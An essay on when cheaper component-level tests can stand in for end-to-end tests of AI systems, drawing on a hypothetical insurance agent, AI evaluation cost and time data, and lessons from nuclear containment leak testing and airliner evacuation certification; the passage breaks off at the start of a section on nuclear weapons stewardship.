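# Whether component-level tests can replace end-to-end tests of AI systems

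## What component-level and end-to-end tests are, and three ways one can replace the other

An end-to-end test of an AI system runs the whole system, or a whole task from start to finish, under conditions close to real use. A component-level test covers one part of the system, or one step of the task, on its own. Software engineers have long distinguished in a similar way between integration tests, which run assembled programs, and unit tests, which run single functions. End-to-end tests of AI systems are slow and expensive, so developers and outside evaluators want to know when cheaper component-level tests can replace them, either permanently or some of the time.

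Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software as well as producing text, to answer customers' letters. A language model drafts replies and decides what to do next. A harness, the software around the model, gives it instructions and memory and passes its requests to tools, which look up policies, send messages and make payments. An output filter blocks messages that contain other people's personal data. A human reviewer approves large payments and any message the filter marks as doubtful. Real agents have similar parts. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists a model, memory, tools and verifiers that check actions, and advises human confirmation for high-impact actions. The harm the insurer most wants to rule out is the agent sending one customer's medical records to another.

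The company tests the filter alone by feeding it 2,000 messages, half of them with personal data planted inside, and counting how many of the planted messages it blocks. It tests the whole system by building a copy of its systems filled with invented customers, letting the agent work through several thousand letters with a reviewer on a normal day's workload, and counting the records that reach the wrong person. The results can disagree. For example, a filter that blocks 99% of planted data in plain text may miss records that the agent attaches as a spreadsheet, and a reviewer who catches nearly every error in a stack of twenty drafts may catch far fewer in a stack of four hundred.

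IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from a Singapore government agency, calls end-to-end testing "output testing" and component-level testing "component testing". It describes two ways to examine a component: testing it in isolation, and running the system with and without it. The second method can explain an end-to-end result, but it doesn't reduce the amount of end-to-end testing, because it requires running the whole system twice.

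Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the whole system. An analysis cited in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) found that over 66% of studies relied almost exclusively on high-level accuracy or success rates. Such a score may cover a whole benchmark task and still leave out much of the system that people use. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) criticize coding benchmarks for omitting the outer software that hands out tasks and routes the results to reviewers. Safety tests can have the same gap. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biology capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. That is a sensible way to measure a model, but SecureBio acknowledged that the results therefore supported no clear conclusion about how accurately the released system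 would refuse harmful requests.

### Dividing by part and dividing by step

The insurer's filter test divides the system by part. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities more often divide a task by step. The steps of a cyberattack include finding a weakness, getting in and moving through the network, and those of a laboratory procedure are planning, design and bench work. SecureBio used both knowledge questions and agent tasks, some of which correspond to steps on a possible pathway to harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of narrow hacking tasks and a simulated network called "The Last Ones". According to the institute's *More compute, more capability*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

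The parts of the insurer's agent can cover for one another, since the filter may stop a message that the model should never have written. But steps come in sequence, so an early failure hides how well the agent would have done the later ones. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents on long tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed poor at reusing a state it had reached earlier in a task. Checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach that state at all. Its final success rate was accurate but didn't measure reuse.

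To test step four of a task alone, the evaluator must supply the results of steps one to three. These are usually tidier than what the agent would have produced, so the step looks easier than it is. Fixing the method in advance can also make the task look harder than it is, because an agent left alone might have found a route that avoids step four.

### Cost and time in 2026

Single agent runs now last hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench gives it 12 hours to reproduce each of 20 research papers from scratch. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents'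 results vary from run to run. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs.

Evaluators can shorten a test to save computation. They can cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 for fixed sets of questions, but only 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks, while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. A ranking isn't enough for a safety decision, which depends on how often one particular system fails. Evaluators can also save by dropping a step. Because many groups could not afford the full PaperBench benchmark, OpenAI built a version in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. This version costs about $4,200 per evaluation, compared with $9,500 for the full benchmark.

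Trials with people take longer still. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Evaluators can finish the automated tests in the lowest tier within a few days. The middle tier adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The top tier takes several weeks and can include human uplift studies, which test whether people do a task better with an AI system than with existing tools such as internet search.

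Evaluators seldom get several weeks before a release. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. For OpenAI's later Astra model it got four business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), although under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days where they used to get weeks, often through one shared connection with a usage cap. Testers may get more time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI would admit outside testers before the launch phase, though it named no partner and set no terms of access. Until then, an outside group with four days can do little more than run automated tests.

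### What each kind of test does better

Component-level tests are quick enough to repeat after every change, and they can show which part is at fault. An end-to-end run of several hours may yield only one pass or fail, and Gorinova and colleagues point out that a fail gives little hint of which component to fix. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of leaked data, where a leak while the agent is using a tool needs a different fix from a leak at the output stage.

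Component tests can also find faults that an end-to-end test misses. IMDA describes an application that happens to give the right answer even though its search component retrieved irrelevant documents. A tester can also put a thousand rare inputs through a filter in an afternoon, while a realistic run of the whole system might produce one of them in a month.

End-to-end tests measure the outcome people care about, including the effects of how the parts interact. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that separate tests of retrieval and text generation may miss bugs in how the two fit together. Such effects can be large. Gorinova and colleagues compare published results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 58.0% of a set of command-line tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. A buyer could not have learned which figure to expect from a test of the model alone. However,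 the wider scope of end-to-end tests also makes their results noisier. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents brings in "a lot more sources of variance".

Component tests locate faults, which is a good reason to run them but not a reason to stop running end-to-end tests. Gorinova and colleagues and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* both recommend using the two together. The argument for replacing end-to-end tests is that component tests cost less and take less time, and it succeeds only if component results predict end-to-end results well enough.

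### False negatives and false positives

An evaluator judges how good a guide component tests are by comparing their results with the end-to-end result, which serves as the standard. A false negative occurs when the component tests pass but the end-to-end test finds a fault. A false positive occurs when the component tests find a fault but the whole system works, perhaps because another part makes up for the weak one. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the "fault" is that the model can do the dangerous task, so a false negative is a dangerous ability that the component tests missed.

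Suppose the insurer has put 200 versions of its agent through both kinds of test, with these invented results:

| | End-to-end test finds a fault | End-to-end test finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests raise an alarm | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Component tests pass | 5 | 150 | 155 |

The false negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the false positive rate is 30 out of 180, or about 17%. Coverage is the share of failures, weighted by how often they occur, that the component tests would catch. If the 20 faults cause failures equally often, coverage is 75%. If one of the five missed faults causes most of the wrongly sent records, coverage is much lower, even though the table is the same.

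The end-to-end result used as the standard can itself be wrong. UK AISI found that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for a model that could do the whole task. About 8% of narrow tasks were likewise solved only by agents with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A component test and an end-to-end test can therefore agree perfectly because the evaluator made too little effort in both to draw out what the model can do.

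### Full replacement, interval extension and screening

Full replacement means dropping the end-to-end test and relying on component tests alone. With the figures above, the insurer runs none of the 200 end-to-end tests and releases five faulty versions. It also stops collecting the data that would reveal a worsening false negative rate. Full replacement therefore needs very strong evidence, which must cover every serious failure path (each specific way the system can cause the harm) and remain true for versions that nobody has built yet.

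Interval extension keeps the end-to-end test but runs it less often, with component tests in between, as nuclear plant operators do with leak tests of reactor containments. If the insurer runs the full test on every tenth version, a fault that the component tests miss can persist through nine releases before the full test exposes it. The insurer needs evidence that such faults are rare and that it can tolerate the damage they do in the meantime. It does not need proof that the component tests catch everything, because each full test can reveal faults they missed and adds to the evidence of how reliable they are. Interval extension offers little protection where a single failure would be catastrophic, because the failure could happen before the next full test.

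Screening uses component tests to decide when an end-to-end test is needed. The insurer would run 45 full tests instead of 200, and 30 of those 45 would find nothing. Those 30 tests waste money but do no harm, so the company can make the alarm more sensitive, accepting more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. Screening needs one-sided evidence, meaning that a pass has to be trustworthy even if an alarm means little. The 155 versions that pass get no end-to-end test, just as in full replacement, so the same five faulty versions get through. Running the full test on a random sample of the versions that pass is a partial remedy, since it gives an estimate of how many faults the screen is missing.

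The tiers in UK AISI's early account are a screening scheme, in which concerning or surprising results from quick automated tests trigger slower tests. The institute described the scheme as a work in progress and said it was an open scientific question how far lower-tier results can stand in for higher-tier ones, and whether they produce false negatives. *More compute, more capability* still lists a related question as an open problem, namely whether runs with a small budget can predict what a model does with a large one.

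### What the decision turns on

All three forms of substitution depend on someone listing the failure paths first. The insurer will test its filter on spreadsheets only if someone has thought that the agent might attach one, and a system that scores well on every listed path can still fail on one missing from the list. Listing the failure paths is the hardest condition to meet for AI systems, and the other conditions depend on it.

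Testers can also calculate a whole system's error rate from the error rates of its components. If a filter misses one bad message in 100 and a reviewer misses one in ten, together they will let through one in 1,000, but only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss the messages the filter missed than any other bad message.

There is less evidence than there appears to be on whether component-level results match end-to-end results. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 348 agent studies, found that 222 reported some local measure of a component's performance, and 142 of those also reported a measured result for the whole task. According to the review, two results in the same paper may not come from the same change to the system, so the 142 studies cannot be counted as 142 comparisons.

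Finally, a measured match can go out of date. UK AISI calls for new tests after changes such as a significant model update, a new tool like web search, or a longer context window. It also lists developments outside the developer's control, such as a new agent framework that makes a model already on the market more capable. The insurer's comparison from last year could stop holding even if the insurer changed nothing in its agent, because customers have started sending letters written by their own agents.

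## A worked case: leak tests of nuclear reactor containments

The containment of a nuclear power plant is the sealed building around the reactor, designed to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. US operators check it for leaks in two ways. They pump air into the whole building and measure how fast it escapes, which is an end-to-end test. They also test each seal and valve separately, which is component-level testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once required the whole-building test about every three years. Operators with a good record can now wait up to 15 years, relying mostly on cheap local tests in between. The NRC and the industry published the data and arithmetic behind this interval extension.

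### The building and its tests

Federal rules known as Appendix J have governed these tests since 1973. No building is perfectly airtight, so each plant has an allowable leak rate, La. La is typically 0.1% of the building's air per day for pressurized-water reactors and 1% for boiling-water reactors, the two types in US plants.

Engineers call the whole-building test the integrated test, or Type A. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the overall leak rate as the sum of leakage through all potential paths, including welds, valves and fittings. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program*, by Dey, Skoblar and colleagues, describes how operators measure it. They shut the reactor down, set the valves as they would be after an accident, and pump in air until the building reaches the peak pressure calculated for such an accident. They then measure the pressure, the humidity, and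 the temperature at 18 to 24 points, and calculate the mass of dry air inside. The leak rate is how fast that mass falls. Because a building may lose only a thousandth of its air in a day, the operators finish by introducing a known flow of air to see whether the instruments register it.

The local tests cover places where something passes through the wall. Type B tests check seals, gaskets, flexible joints and airlocks. A crew pressurizes the small space behind a seal and measures the loss, usually in under an hour. Type C tests check the isolation valves, which close off pipes that run through the wall. Each Type C test takes from about an hour to 16 hours. Neither type checks the steel liner between these places.

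In the NRC review *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J*, Kauffman (2002) put the cost of one integrated test at about $1.89 million, including labor, rented equipment and replacement electricity. The measurement usually takes no more than 24 hours, but preparation and depressurizing extend the whole test to three to five days. Nobody can work inside the building during the test, so it usually delays the reactor's restart. A full set of local tests for a typical plant costs about $165,000, roughly one-eleventh as much. The average plant has some 110 penetrations to cover, but crews can usually test them while other shutdown work continues.

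### From three tests in ten years to one in fifteen

Appendix J originally required three integrated tests every ten years, or about one every 40 months (Federal Register, 1994). Operators had to run local tests at least every two years, and more often for airlocks. If a building failed two integrated tests in a row, the operator had to repeat the test at every refueling, or about every 18 months, until the building passed twice in a row. According to Kauffman, these frequencies came from conservative engineering judgment.

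In 1979 staff at one plant discovered that it had been running for about a year and a half with two exhaust valves open. To decide whether to require continuous monitoring, the NRC looked at how operators had found leaks in the past. *Technical Findings and Regulatory Analysis for Generic Safety Issue II.E.4.3* (Serkiz, 1988, NUREG-1273) reviewed 3,447 reported events from 1965 to 1983. Staff had noticed 1,258 immediately. Of the roughly 2,190 others, Type C tests accounted for 1,785 and Type B tests for 382. Only 25, or about 1%, were detectable by the integrated test alone.

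By simple count, the local tests caught about 99% of the leaks that took a test to find. But that figure counts a pinhole the same as an open hatch. For 1,569 of the events, the operators' reports gave too little information to estimate the size of the leak. Kauffman also noted that the study had not assessed the risk from leaks that only the integrated test could find.

Serkiz recommended against testing less often because only the integrated test checks the whole building. Seven years later the NRC lengthened the interval anyway, partly because it had set out to relax requirements that cost a great deal and added little safety, and partly because of a growing body of research on what leaks would do in an accident. Most of the danger to the public comes from accidents that break the containment open or bypass it through a connected pipe, and ordinary leakage matters little by comparison.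 Serkiz had already reported an estimate for the Surry plant in Virginia that increasing the leak rate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 100% of the air per day, would raise the expected public dose by only about 15%. A larger NRC risk study in 1990 supported this conclusion.

Dey and colleagues provided the technical basis for the new rule in NUREG-1493, a report published in September 1995. They found that cutting integrated tests from three in ten years to one would cause an "imperceptible" increase in risk. That month the NRC added a voluntary alternative to Appendix J, called Option B. An operator could wait ten years between integrated tests if the building had passed two in a row, at least 24 months apart. Most Type B tests could also wait up to ten years, and Type C tests up to five. The limit for valves was shorter because the data on them were uncertain.

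When the NRC made the integrated test less frequent under Option B, it also required operators to run every test at full accident pressure. The original rule had let them test at a lower pressure and extrapolate. For a similar reason, the agency rejected continuous monitoring as a replacement for the test. Monitoring systems could detect a large leak within a day to several weeks, but they worked at the low pressures of normal operation, and Dey and colleagues found no reliable way to predict leakage at accident pressure from leakage at low pressure.

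By 2002 every operating US plant had adopted at least part of Option B. Kauffman reported an estimate that moving to one integrated test every ten years would cut the cost of those tests by about 67%. Around 2001, many operators began asking for a single extension to 15 years. The NRC later allowed longer intervals through license amendments, such as those requested in 2019 for the two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania. The NRC's regulatory guide *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (2023) endorses intervals of up to 15 years for integrated tests and 75 months for Type C tests.

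The old schedule remains available as Option A. Operators who follow it must run three integrated tests in each of the plant's inspection intervals, rather than in each ten-year period as before, according to the Federal Register's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers Code Cases and Update Frequency; Correction* (2024). In August 2025, Limerick's operator asked for a one-time extension past 15 years at both reactors, then withdrew the request for Unit 1 but not for Unit 2, according to the NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Limerick Generating Station, Unit 1; License Amendment Application* (2026). The rules may change again, because the NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is part of a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations.

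### The calculation behind the 15-year interval

The industry's main argument for a 15-year interval between tests came from *Risk Impact Assessment of Extended Integrated Leak Rate Testing Intervals* (Gisclon 2008), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry. Gisclon set out to estimate how often a longer interval would turn a core-melt accident into a large release of radioactivity.

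He started with the record of past tests. Three rounds of data collection, in 1994, 2001 and 2007, had documented 144, 38 and 35 integrated tests, or 217 in all. He also compiled 71 cases of leaks or damaged liners from those surveys and from other industry reports. He then removed every case that a longer interval between integrated tests would not affect:

| Cases removed | Cases left |
|---|---|
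| None | 71 |
| Leaks no larger than the allowable rate | 39 |
| Leaks found by local tests, or steam generator leaks that normal operation reveals | 19 |
| Leaks the integrated test found only because it came before the local tests | 16 |
| Leaks found by inspections or other means | 9 |
| Leaks that the next local test or refueling would probably have exposed | 5 |
| Two leaks that a local test should have caught, and one of unknown cause | 2 |

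No local test would have found the problem in either of the last two cases. In one, someone had drilled two holes in a containment liner. In the other, a radiation monitor came out of its fitting during an integrated test, leaving a leak of 1.4 times La.

Next, Gisclon asked how many of the leaks were large enough to cause a large early release. This means, roughly, that the building loses its entire volume of air within about four hours, before people nearby have time to take protective action. That takes a leak of 600 to 6,000 times La, depending on the plant. To be cautious, he set the threshold at 100 times La. The largest leak anyone had measured, which a local test had found, was 21 times La, so he counted no large leaks.

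Zero failures in 217 tests does not mean that the true rate is zero. Gisclon used the Jeffreys estimate, a standard statistical method which in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the record:

(0 + 1/2) / (217 + 1) ≈ 0.0023

On this estimate, a building has about a 0.23% chance of having a large leak that only the integrated test would reveal. But the rate could be higher, since finding no failures in 217 independent tests is compatible with a rate as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence.

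The third step was to adjust for the longer interval between tests. If a leak is equally likely to start at any time, it goes undetected for half the interval on average. Gisclon treated three tests in ten years as one every 36 months, so the average leak would go undetected for 18 months. Testing every ten years raises that average to 60 months, a factor of 3.3, and testing every 15 years raises it to 90 months, a factor of 5. He assumed that the chance that the building has a leak at any given moment rises by the same factors.

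Earlier analysts had got this step wrong. In its first study, in 1994, EPRI reasoned that integrated tests find 3% of leaks, that the longer interval would raise this to 10%, and that the dose to the public from such leaks would therefore rise by a tenth. That dose would actually more than triple. NUREG-1493 used the same kind of multiplier. The correct annual dose in EPRI's example was about 0.023 person-rem (a measure of dose added up over everyone exposed), not 0.0077. The NRC had changed its rule partly on the basis of an estimate that was too low by a factor of three. The conclusion still held, but only because leakage contributes so little to the total risk. The dose from all accidents was 22 person-rem.

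Finally, Gisclon multiplied the chance of a leak by the chance of an accident. His first example was the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with an estimated core-damage frequency of 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one in 63,000 years of operation. He left out accidents in which a leak would make no difference, either because the building's sprays would prevent a large release or because one would happen anyway. The remaining frequency, multiplied by 0.0023, gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

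| | Three tests in 10 years | One in 10 years | One in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a leak goes undetected | 18 months | 60 months | 90 months |
| Large early releases through such a leak, per year | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Going from the original schedule to one test in 15 years therefore adds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ large early releases per year, or one in seven million years of operation. NRC guidance calls an increase below 10⁻⁷ "very small" and one below 10⁻⁶ "small", and sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for the total. Vogtle's increase is "small", and its total stays far below the limit. Even with the pessimistic leak rate of 1.4%, the increase would be about 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, just within the "small" range.

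The increase is larger in relative terms. Vogtle's estimated frequency of large early releases from all other causes was about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ per year, so with a 15-year test interval, undetected leaks would account for roughly three quarters of the total. The expected public dose would rise by about 11%. Gisclon's limit for a "very small" increase was 1% or 1 person-rem per year, whichever was less restrictive, and Vogtle met the second limit, with an increase of about 0.004 person-rem per year. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a leak of 100 times La is smaller than a true large release requires. Even so, the case for a 15-year interval depended on the risk being very small to begin with.

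The method doesn't suit every plant. Some plants rely on pressure inside the containment to keep emergency cooling pumps working, so a leak could contribute to core damage as well as let radioactive material escape. Gisclon acknowledged that his analysis was not detailed enough for those plants and that they might need a traditional license application.

### Where the evidence is weak

The count of zero depends on how analysts classified the failures. NUREG-1493 had reported 23 failures among the 144 tests in the first survey, but Gisclon decided that none should count. Fourteen came from adding leaks that local tests had already found, four from steam generators, and three from mistakes in setting up or checking the test. The last two were leaks that local tests should have caught but had missed, and he excluded them because the next local test would be expected to find them. These judgments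 are reasonable, but an industry body made them after seeing the results, and in some cases it credited local tests with leaks they had missed.

The sizes of the leaks are also uncertain. Four of the last five cases in Gisclon's table, including the holes in the liner, had no measured leak rate. He inferred from the descriptions that these leaks were not large, but conceded that this was not proven. Operators may not record a leak's size because it is trivial and easy to fix, or because it is beyond the range of their instruments. At Quad Cities in Illinois in 1982, a seal at the top of the containment leaked too much to measure.

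Gisclon used data from 217 integrated tests, perhaps half of the more than 400 he estimated US operators had run. His leak estimate is too high if the undocumented tests also found no large leaks, but it could be too low if operators were less likely to document bad results.

Corrosion is a different problem because it gets worse with age. The calculation assumes that leaks start at a constant rate, and much of the evidence for the local tests dates from before 1983, when the buildings were younger. Gisclon cited cases at the Brunswick and North Anna plants where corrosion had gone through the steel, and he handled the risk with a separate sensitivity analysis. Rust on the hidden side of a liner is hard for inspectors to see, and local tests of seals and valves would not detect it.

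A longer interval also slows the collection of evidence on whether that interval is safe. Kauffman concluded that Option B had maintained safety, but warned that operators would probably take longer to discover a degraded containment and that very little failure data had accumulated since the change. The data are scarce partly because tests are less frequent. A hundred reactors on the original schedule produce about 30 integrated tests a year. At one test every 15 years they produce about seven, so collecting the same amount of evidence takes more than four times as long.

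### Repairs before the test and the "as found" rule

Operators had also misunderstood how the two kinds of test fit together. The NRC's *Containment Integrated Leak Rate Tests* (1985), a notice to all nuclear plants, warned that many utilities were running the local tests during a shutdown, repairing whatever leaked, and then running the integrated test and reporting a pass. But the integrated test was supposed to show the building's condition after a period of service, and the repairs had already changed that condition.

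To remedy this, the NRC made operators calculate the "as found" leak rate, meaning the rate before any repairs. They had to measure the leak through each repaired path before and after the work and add the difference to the integrated result. For two valves in series on one pipe, the smaller leak counts, because air has to get past both. Leaks through parallel paths are added together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a building leaks 0.8 times La when tested after repairs. Before the repairs, two valves in series leaked 0.9 and 0.4 times La, so their path counted as leaking the smaller amount, 0.4. After the repairs, the path leaks 0.1. The operator must add the difference of 0.3 to the building's result. This makes the "as found" result 1.1 times La, so the building fails instead of passing.

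At Big Rock Point in Michigan, the operator repaired several badly leaking valves in 1982 and then reported a successful integrated test. The NRC added the leakage from before the repairs to the test result and ruled that the building had failed for the second time in a row, which meant more frequent testing. It reached the same decision at Quad Cities. The operator of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin argued that the local and integrated tests were separate events on separate schedules. The NRC disagreed and issued a notice of violation in 1984.

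If the plant had operated normally at some point between the local tests and the integrated test, the operator didn't need to add anything back, because the integrated result would again reflect the building in service.

AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example tests its output filter, fixes the gaps it finds, and then tests the whole agent. The end-to-end result helps in judging the filter tests because it shows what they missed, but it doesn't show how often the agent customers used last month sent records to the wrong person. To learn both, the insurer has to keep the results from before and after the repairs.

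### What made the longer interval defensible

The NRC could list nearly all the ways air might escape, because a containment consists of a wall and a known set of penetrations through it. The list omitted some unplanned events, such as a worker drilling through the liner, but it included the wall as a place where leaks could occur. An AI agent that can write code and use tools has no comparable boundary, so its developers cannot list the possible failure paths in the same way.

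Regulators also had decades of results from both kinds of test on the same buildings. They could estimate what the local tests missed because those results included 25 events that only an integrated test could detect. Without data on those events, a high pass rate on local tests would have been weak evidence about the whole building. Few AI developers have a comparable record of component-level and end-to-end tests on the same systems.

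A containment changes little between tests, so old results remain relevant. Even so, the only failure in the 2001 survey came from a modification, when construction debris contaminated a penetration and the local test afterwards missed it. A single model update can change an AI system much more than that, and the 217 tests would have been much weaker evidence if the containments had changed as much every few months.

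Inspections covered some of what the local tests could not check. When the NRC introduced Option B, it kept the requirement for three visual inspections of the containment every ten years, although the industry argued that other rules already covered them. Inspectors can see damage to accessible parts of the liner without pressurizing the building. The longer interval also depended on good results. Under the industry's guidelines, an operator can't extend the interval if local tests can't identify a leak at a penetration.

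A missed leak was also unlikely to hurt anyone, because a leak is dangerous only if the core is damaged too, which at Vogtle was expected about once in 63,000 years. The NRC could therefore accept leaks going undetected for years. A fault in the insurer's agent can cause harm by itself, such as sending out medical records on the first day, so the same interval between full tests would be much harder to justify.

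The NRC never let the local tests replace the integrated test altogether. EPRI's *Integrated Leak Rate Testing Experience* (2026) still describes the integrated test as a long-established regulatory requirement. Operators can postpone the test, but they must eventually pressurize the whole building.

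## Aircraft, weapons and spacecraft: where whole-system tests were dropped

Aircraft manufacturers and the US weapons laboratories have gone further than nuclear plant operators by sometimes skipping the full test, with official approval. Three space projects also skipped the full test or ran only parts of it, and they launched with faults that a whole-system test could have exposed.

### Evacuating an airliner in 90 seconds

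The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires that everyone aboard a full airplane with more than 44 passenger seats be able to reach the ground within 90 seconds. The manufacturer must show this with a live trial, unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a combination of analysis and testing would provide equivalent data.

In an evacuation trial, volunteers fill the seats of a darkened airplane, and bags, pillows and blankets are scattered in the aisles. At most half the exits work, and neither the crew nor the volunteers know which. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993), part of a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 166 of 2,571 participants were injured in seven trials between 1972 and 1980, and 212 of 3,761 in twelve trials between 1981 and 1991. A trial of a wide-body airplane could cost $2 million, but manufacturers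 said they wanted an alternative because of the injuries.

The FAA had accepted analysis for small changes to an airplane since 1967. In 1978 it extended the option to larger changes, but stopped accepting analysis without tests to support it. The worst accident came in October 1991, when Douglas Aircraft tried to evacuate 410 volunteers from an MD-11 and 47 people were injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Beach Woman Paralyzed in Airplane Evacuation Drill*. Dorothy Myles, whom the company had paid $49 to take part, tripped at the top of a slide and fell headfirst. The fall broke her spine and left her paralyzed, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

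The manufacturer still needed approval for 410 seats, and its staff said California's safety agency would not let it repeat the trial with slides in total darkness. So in December 1992 it tested the slides separately. It timed how long the doors took to open with and without slides, and ran ten tests with 100 people each to measure how fast they could pass through the doors. From these results it calculated that evacuating in 62 seconds without slides was equivalent to 90 seconds with them. It then ran the evacuation with ramps in place of slides, which took 56 seconds. The whole testing program caused only four minor injuries, and the FAA accepted the result. The company had removed the most dangerous part of the trial but still tested whether a crew could evacuate a full cabin.

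Other manufacturers rely on calculation for the whole evacuation. FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), its guidance on such analyses, gives a formula for each exit:

total time = preparation time + (number of people − 1) × average time per person

Preparation lasts until the first person reaches the ground, so it includes opening the door, inflating the slide and any hesitation before the first jump. In a trial of the Boeing 757-200, preparation at the front left door took 8.1 seconds, and then one person followed every 0.847 seconds. If a new seating plan sent 80 people to that door, they would need 8.1 + 79 × 0.847, or about 75 seconds. At the rear left door, where preparation took 10 seconds and the interval was 1.154 seconds, the same 80 people would need 101 seconds. Whether the airplane passed would depend on how well the crew divided the passengers between the doors.

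The FAA also asks for a safety margin of nine seconds, a tenth of the limit, but it adds up the spare time at all the exits. An airplane with four working exits could meet this requirement with a little over two seconds to spare at each, which is a thin margin for a calculation that may use average speeds.

The guidance is stricter about how people and equipment interact. A manufacturer can enter a new slide's inflation time directly into the formula, because inflation doesn't depend on the passengers. But it may have to test under trial conditions whether people hesitate to jump onto that slide in the dark. If the analysis assumes that passengers will walk past one working exit to reach another, the manufacturer must cite a full trial in which passengers did so, at the same type of exit and in an airplane with the same number of aisles. If part tests and analysis cannot establish the effect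 of a change, the FAA expects a full trial. As of 2012, it had not accepted any computer model as a substitute.

A calculation can still leave out something important. In 1984 Boeing proposed sealing one of the five pairs of main-deck exits on some 747s and reducing the maximum number of passengers from 550 to 440. The number of people per exit stayed the same, so the calculated evacuation time did too, although some exits would be more than 60 feet apart. The formula had no term for the distance to an exit, so it could not settle whether the change was safe. A regional FAA office approved the change on the basis of analysis. Flight attendants' unions protested, and after a congressional hearing in 1985 the head of the FAA reversed course. In 1989 the agency barred manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet. Boeing objected that Lockheed's L-1011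 already had gaps that long and could keep flying with them.

Manufacturers now use analysis more often than evacuation trials. *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (Hampton, 2020), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reviewed 43 trials and 29 analyses from 1966 to 2017. Manufacturers ran 13 trials and 6 analyses in the 1980s, compared with 2 trials and 9 analyses from 2010 to 2017. The FAA had certified six of the ten most common models in the US fleet by analysis, and 19 of the 29 analyses were used to increase the number of seats.

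These analyses can rely on old data. The analysis for a model certified in 2018 relied partly on a trial from 1974. Another manufacturer used results about 12 years old to calculate that people could get out through a certain door within the 90-second limit. Hampton found that newer results, which were only three years old and also available, gave a time over the limit for the same door. A third manufacturer left the flight attendants' exit times out of two analyses because the attendants had checked the cabin before leaving, and the FAA approved both. As with the reactor tests, fewer full trials also mean less new data for checking the analyses.

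Data from real evacuations don't show how well analysis substitutes for a trial. The FAA (2022) told Congress that a review of nearly 300 real evacuations over a decade had found a very high level of safety. That is good evidence about evacuations in general, but it doesn't compare airplanes certified by trial with those certified by analysis. Of 40 investigation reports that Hampton examined, only seven contained evacuation times or enough detail to estimate them, and the times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes. In several of the slow cases, passengers took their bags, or the cabin crew and pilots failed to communicate. The trials leave out panic, smoke and passengers taking their luggage, so an analysis that reproduced a trial perfectly would leave them out too. The FAA has responded that survival also depends on other protections, such as materials that burn slowly, according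 to Aviation Week's *FAA To Study Evacuation Data, Protocols*.

The argument is now about crew numbers. The FAA certified American Airlines' 787-9P with a minimum of seven flight attendants for eight exit doors, after watching the airline complete evacuation demonstrations with seven. According to CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact of reduced flight*, two senators objected that one attendant might have to manage two doors up to 19 feet apart.

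### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Congress imposed a moratorium that year, and later presidents kept it in place for reasons of policy, not cost or danger to the testers. The government still needed to know whether aging weapons would work, so in 1993 Congress set up the stockpile stewardship program to find out without exploding them.

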